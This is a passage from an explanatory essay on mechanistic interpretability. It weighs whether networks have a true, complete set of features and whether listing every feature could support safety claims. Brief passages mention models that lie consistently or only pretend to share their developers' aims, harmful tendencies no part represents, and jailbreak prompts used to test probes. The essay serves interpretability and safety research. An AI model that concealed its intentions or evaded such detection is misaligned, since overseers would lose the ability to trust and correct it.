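Either claim could be true without the other. The onion in small recurrent networks is easy to understand, but it stores a token's position as a length instead of a direction. A network might also consist entirely of atoms, some of which make sense only within the procedure they belong to. Smith's example is a loop counter. A program that repeats a step five times needs a variable that runs from 1 to 5, but this variable need not match anything in the program's input or output. Someone who judged atoms by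 the inputs that activate them would probably call the counter uninterpretable. The Llama neuron for adding a number ending in 7 to one ending in 6 is a mild case of this.

An atom's meaning may also vary with the task. Smith used autoencoder latents to study how small Pythia models handle relative clauses, and some latents seemed to represent whether a noun was singular or plural. But many of these latents seemed to have a more specific role on the inputs that activated them most across the whole dataset. He concludes that a feature's meaning is its use in the network, which can vary.

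### Knowledge that no part stores

Smith's main objection to the strong version comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who attacked the assumption that there is "no computation without representation". A system represents something explicitly if one of its parts stands for that thing, as a cell in a spreadsheet stands for a price. It represents something tacitly if it behaves as though it had the information but no part stands for it. Some knowledge must be tacit, because explicit representations need something to act on them. If a chess player chooses a move by consulting a mental chess board, something still has to choose the move on that board, and a second board inside the first would have the same problem.

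Smith applies this to the rule for moving a knight. A network could store the rule and look it up, or it could have weights that connect each position of the knight to the squares it can reach. An empty board allows 336 knight moves, and a network with a connection for each of them would always move knights legally. Directions could represent every position and legal move without any activation representing the rule.

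This example doesn't refute the strong version, because one can deny that the rule is a feature and still treat "The knight is on b1" and "c3 is a legal move" as atoms. But it counts against the claim that a complete catalogue of atoms describes the whole computation, since the catalogue would leave out the rule. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar criticism of dictionary learning, the family of methods that includes sparse autoencoders. These methods decompose the activations that enter and leave a network's mechanisms, but not the mechanisms themselves. As Smith points out, finding a latent for Arabic doesn't show whether the model recognises the alphabet or the grammar.

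Another of his examples is AlphaZero, a chess program that combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. If it chooses move A over move B because a deep search found better positions after A, Smith argues, the reasons for this choice may not be explicit anywhere except at the level of the whole system. He concedes in a footnote that the decision itself probably is explicit at some point. The search also keeps an average value for each move, so A's higher score is explicit too. But the kind of reason a chess player would give, such as that B exposes the king, may not be. The search runs outside AlphaZero's neural network, and Smith would be surprised to find a literal tree search in a language model's weights. The example still shows that tacit computation is possible, which is his purpose in using it.

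The example most relevant to safety is a bacterium, which pursues reproduction effectively through many separate behaviours, although no part of it represents that goal. Biologists who searched for such a part and found none would be wrong to predict that the bacterium won't reproduce. A model could likewise have a harmful tendency that no part of it represents.

Some tendencies are probably more likely to be tacit than others. A fixed habit of agreeing with users could easily be tacit, because the network would not have to keep track of anything. To lie consistently about a particular fact, a network would have to distinguish the true answer from the one it gives. Both answers change from one conversation to the next, so something in the activations must change with them. Even then, deception need not correspond to a single direction.

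### Unreadable features or none

One commenter on the essay noted that the strong version could be false, or true of features that people can't interpret, and that existing techniques can't yet distinguish these cases. In either case, a sparse autoencoder might produce some clear latents, others that nobody can label, and some error. In the commenter's experiments, steering models with many concepts had worked poorly, which seemed like weak evidence against the strong version. But steering can also work poorly because the researchers chose a bad direction for the concept.

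Smith agreed that the strong version is hard to test by itself. He suggested that if it were true, a wide enough and well-tuned autoencoder should converge on a fixed set of features, perhaps with a visible change in the trend once it had found them all. At the time he knew of no evidence for this, even in toy models.

Later results are mixed. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg found that many latents persist as dictionaries grow. But in tests by Korznikov and colleagues on synthetic data, most kinds of autoencoder missed most of the known features, so autoencoders' failure to converge doesn't show that a network has no features.

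Starting from a mechanism gives a clearer test than starting from a dictionary. If researchers understand what a part of the network does and directions can't describe it, the strong version is false for that network, even if every other feature is readable. The onion is such a case. Sharkey and colleagues cite it among results that refute the strong version for some models, but they don't claim that it is false for all models.

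### Checking every feature

Enumerative safety is the hope of making strong claims about a system by listing all its features and checking whether any are dangerous. Elhage and colleagues wanted a complete list for this purpose. Smith argues that the plan assumes the strong feature hypothesis, even if few researchers would defend it when stated explicitly.

"No feature in this model has to do with deceiving its user" is a claim about every feature in the model, so a partial list gives it only partial support. Suppose you think there is a 10% chance that a model has a dangerous feature, and at most one. You then examine a list that contains a share c of the model's features, where each feature was equally likely to make the list. If you find nothing dangerous, the chance that the model has a dangerous feature falls to

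0.1(1 − c) / (1 − 0.1c)

| Share of features on the list | Remaining chance of a dangerous feature |
|---|---|
| 9% | 9.2% |
| 43% | 6.0% |
| 90% | 1.1% |
| 99% | 0.1% |

The first two shares are recovery rates from Korznikov and colleagues' synthetic data. Even these rows may be too optimistic, because the autoencoders mainly found common features, and a dangerous feature might be rare. The calculation also assumes that you would recognise the feature on the list, that it isn't tacit, and that the danger doesn't come from a combination of harmless features.

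Detecting one known property is much easier than listing every feature a model represents. To detect requests for help with a crime, researchers can collect labelled examples, train a classifier and measure its mistakes on new examples, without knowing what else the model represents. Smith makes the same distinction between existence proofs and exhaustive guarantees. If researchers find a direction that controls a worrying behaviour, they have shown that the direction exists, even if their list of features is incomplete.

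Researchers may also want to find properties that nobody has thought of, for which they have no labelled examples. Peng, Movva and colleagues, in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, argue that sparse autoencoders are especially good at this, even if they are less effective for acting on known concepts. Discovery doesn't require a complete list of features, because each find is useful by itself. But an unsuccessful search is weak evidence that there was nothing to find.

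### Why DeepMind changed course

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues announced that their team at Google DeepMind would give lower priority to fundamental research on sparse autoencoders, partly because of an experiment on detecting harmful requests.

The team trained classifiers on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 others from different datasets. The test prompts included unfamiliar jailbreaks, which are additions meant to get a model to answer harmful requests, and harmless tasks involving harmful text, such as repeating it in capitals. A linear probe on the activations of Gemma 2 9B was nearly perfect, even on these prompts. A probe limited to one autoencoder latent failed to fit the training data. With about 20 latents, it did well on prompts like those in training but clearly worse on the unfamiliar ones. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about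 half the gap.

A linear probe on the autoencoder's reconstructed activations also did worse, which suggests that the autoencoder had discarded relevant information. Smith and colleagues consider several explanations. One is that the model doesn't treat harmful intent as one basic concept, so the probe found a useful mixture and the autoencoder worked as intended. Another is that the concept is there and the autoencoder missed it. Either way, the autoencoder was the worse tool for this task, but the experiment doesn't show whether the model has a true set of features.

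The latents did help the team find a flaw in their data. Harmful and harmless prompts differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets, and a classifier could have relied on those differences. However, in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) looked for flaws of this kind and got similar results with simpler methods.

The team's broader reasons relate more directly to uniqueness. Researchers have no true features to compare latents with, and Smith and colleagues are unsure whether "true concepts" exist. They also argue that a decent approximation may be enough for important goals, such as detecting a model that only pretends to share its developers' aims. They add that if autoencoders were a big step forward, it should not be so hard to find tasks where autoencoders beat simpler methods. The team still expected autoencoders to be useful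 for exploring unexplained behaviour.

*Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, December 2025) described the team's wider move away from complete reverse engineering and towards proxy tasks, which are measurable tasks that stand in for a safety goal. Barez and colleagues now list "pragmatic" and "ambitious" interpretability as separate research orientations. A proxy task removes the need for a list of true features, but researchers have to show that success on the task carries over to the goal. A probe that detects harmful requests may not help against a model that hides its intentions, because there are few labelled examples of such concealment.

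### Six kinds of claim

To keep such goals apart, Shi and colleagues distinguish six levels of claims about features:

| Level | What it takes to support the claim |
|---|---|
| 1. Representation | Some decoder estimates the feature from the activations better than one could without them |
| 2. Accessibility | A decoder of a stated type recovers the feature's strength within a stated tolerance |
| 3. Identification | Researchers recover the feature's direction from samples of activations, up to order, sign and scale |
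| 4. Functional substitution | The model behaves the same when reconstructions replace its activations |
| 5. Causal deployment | Changing the feature changes behaviour through the claimed pathway |
| 6. Mechanistic faithfulness | An account based on features predicts the effects of changes that researchers did not use to build it |

Only identifying a model's own features directly requires the activations to determine a unique set of directions. DeepMind's linear probe shows that harmful intent can be read from the activations, but not that the probe's direction is one of the model's own features.

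Reaching a higher level doesn't guarantee reaching the ones below it. Researchers could identify the plane for the days of the week exactly without showing that later layers use it. They could also replace activations with reconstructions that preserve the model's outputs but change how it computes them.

Substitution is also a matter of degree. Sharkey and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers replaced activations in GPT-4 with reconstructions from a dictionary of 16 million latents. The model's loss then matched that of a model trained with 10% of the compute used to train GPT-4. Whether this drop in performance is acceptable depends on the purpose.

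Enumerative safety would require identifying every feature and faithfully describing how the network uses them. At the other levels, several different dictionaries can succeed, so researchers need some other way to choose between them.

### The shortest description

One option is to prefer the dictionary that gives the shortest description of the activations. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, imagine sending a network's activations to a friend. The sender transmits the decoder once and then, for each token, which latents are active and how strongly. The best dictionary needs the fewest bits while keeping the error below a chosen tolerance. If L of the D latents are active and each strength takes B bits, the cost per token is at most about

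L × (B + log₂ D)

where log₂ D is the number of bits needed to name one latent.

For a GPT-2 dictionary with 25,000 latents, 65 of them active and 7 bits per strength, this gives 65 × (7 + 14.6), or about 1,405 bits. Sending the layer's 768 coordinates directly would take 5,376 bits. At the other extreme, a dictionary could have a separate latent for every possible text of 128 tokens, so that only one is ever active. Ayonrinde and colleagues give 13,993 bits for this, but they seem to have multiplied by the 7 bits for the strength, which their formula adds. Naming one of the 50,257¹²⁸ texts takes about 1,999 bits, so the total should be about 2,006. The ordinary dictionary still has the shortest description, though by a smaller margin. The comparison favours it slightly, because it explains only 93% of the variance while the other two methods lose nothing.

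Sparsity alone would favour a dictionary with one latent per text. Minimising description length favours a smaller dictionary, because naming each latent takes more bits as the dictionary grows. Ayonrinde and colleagues tested this on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, using autoencoders with the same reconstruction error. The widest dictionaries had latents that looked almost like whole digits, while those with many active latents had small fragments. The dictionary that gave the shortest description had latents for strokes that can occur in several digits.

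The same principle can settle when a combination of features deserves its own latent. If a latent is active with probability p, encoding whether it is active takes an average of

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits. Suppose two features are each present on 10% of inputs, always at the same strength. The dictionary can contain a latent for each, or it can add a third latent for inputs with both and reserve the other two for inputs with only one.

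| Inputs with both features | Active latents: two-latent / three-latent dictionary | Bits: two-latent / three-latent dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent) | 0.20 / 0.19 | 0.94 / 0.95 |
| 5% | 0.20 / 0.15 | 0.94 / 0.86 |

The third latent always reduces the number of active latents, but it shortens the description only if the two features occur together often enough.

This doesn't prevent absorption of the feature "animal". In the earlier example, "animal" was present on 10% of inputs and "dog" on 2%, always together with "animal". Separate latents for the two take H(0.10) + H(0.02), or 0.610 bits. The mixed dictionary, whose first latent is active only for animals other than dogs, takes H(0.08) + H(0.02), or 0.544 bits.

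Ayonrinde and colleagues suggest a hierarchical code for such cases. The sender mentions dogs only when "animal" is active, which reduces the original pair's average description length to H(0.10) + 0.10 × H(0.2), or 0.541 bits. That is slightly less than the figure for the mixed dictionary. But the mixed dictionary's latents are never active together, and a sender who exploits this also needs only 0.541 bits. No code can do better on average, because that is the minimum needed to tell the three kinds of input apart. Which dictionary is preferred therefore depends on the codes the researcher allows.

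The researcher also has to choose the tolerance, the precision of the strengths and the measure of error, which could be reconstruction error or the effect on the model's loss. Ayonrinde and colleagues also require what they call independent additivity, which means that the explanation of several latents together should be roughly the sum of their separate explanations. Without it, someone studying 25,000 latents might have to consider 312 million pairs. This requirement comes from the limits of human readers, and the network need not satisfy it. Ayonrinde and colleagues do not guarantee that their latents are the factors that generated the data.

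### Prediction, intervention and repetition

Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve other practical goals. Under this definition, researchers can compare two dictionaries by how well explanations based on them predict behaviour on new inputs. They have to choose the inputs, the behaviour and the accuracy required. They also have to limit the explanation's complexity, since a copy of the network would predict its behaviour perfectly without explaining it.

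Accurately predicting a system's outputs may not favour one account of its internal workings over another. Smith notes that one can predict a calculator's answers with ordinary arithmetic, whatever its circuits do. A calculator that returns 56 for 7 × 8 might have looked up the product in a table or added 8 seven times. To tell which, one would have to open it and change something inside.

Researchers can make that question precise by changing an activation along a direction and measuring whether the output changes as their explanation predicts. They choose the size of the change, the replacement value and the outputs to measure. They also have to restrict the maps they allow between the network and the explanation, because otherwise almost any explanation could pass the test. A successful intervention shows that a direction affects the output, but other directions may work equally well.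 In Pythia, for example, the latents for "the" and for possessives both raised the logit of "aim".

Consistency across runs measures how much a dictionary depends on chance in training. Autoencoders that differ only in their random seed often learn different latents. To measure consistency, researchers have to decide how similar two latents must be to count as the same and which training conditions may vary. Sharkey and colleagues report that autoencoders trained on ordinary text generally lack good latents for refusing harmful requests, while those trained on chats have them. Such a difference provides information about the data and needn't be a defect. Consistency also doesn't prove that the latents are correct, as the example of animals and dogs showed.

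These criteria can also favour different dictionaries. One with fewer latents may be shorter and more consistent, while a larger one may allow more precise interventions. Researchers who want to find a bug and researchers who want to compress activations could reasonably disagree about which is better without either being wrong about the network.

### The case for a true set

Sharkey and colleagues report broad agreement that how to divide networks into atomic units is still a central problem. They find no satisfying formal definition of a feature and consider it unclear whether the superposition hypothesis is fundamentally valid or only useful in practice. If it is only useful in practice, methods other than dictionary learning may divide networks better. Attempts to start from theories of causality have not yet produced canonical units either. Sharkey and colleagues add that even confused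 concepts can help a field make progress.

Defenders of a true set of features can reply that an unfinished definition is not evidence against the thing being defined. They can point to the toy models of Elhage and colleagues, in which superposition is the "ground truth" rather than a convenient description of the results. Elhage and colleagues suggest that real networks may noisily simulate much larger, sparser networks that have the same features without interference. On this view, the features are as definite as the neurons of the larger network would be.

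The failures of autoencoders are weaker evidence against this view than they seem, because the synthetic data showed that autoencoders can miss most features even when a true set exists.

Similarity between separately trained models is the best positive evidence. Dravid and colleagues compared language models from four families, with up to 30 billion parameters, on about 10 million tokens. They matched two neurons if each had the activations most strongly correlated with the other's. The number of matches grew roughly as the number of neurons raised to a power between 0.5 and 0.7. Untrained networks had very few matches and showed no such trend. The matched neurons became more selective in larger models. The pattern also appeared when they matched neurons in image generators with neurons in models trained for quite different purposes, such as relating images to text.

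The matching rule has no minimum correlation, so some of the pairs may not be very similar. But the matching uses no labels, so the result is hard to explain if features exist only in the minds of the researchers who label them. The control with untrained networks also helps address the problem that random networks can have interpretable latents. If the structure of the inputs were enough to produce matching neurons, the untrained networks should have had many more matches.

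The same curve has an exponent of 0.6, so a model with ten times as many neurons has only about four times as many matches, and the share of neurons with a match falls by about 60%. Dravid and colleagues explain this with a mathematical model in which features compete for a limited number of neurons. The most important features get neurons mostly to themselves, which makes them easy to match, while each network mixes the remaining features across neurons in its own way. A true set of features could therefore exist even though most neurons have no match. But the mathematical model assumes a list of features ranked by importance, so its good fit can't confirm that such a list exists. Neurons might also lack matches because the networks learned different things.

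Cross-model similarity is thus good evidence that some features are more than a researcher's choice of words, which supports the weak version of the hypothesis. It is much weaker evidence for a complete set of features, because two networks trained on similar data could share most of their important features and still differ in rare ones, which enumerative safety would depend on.
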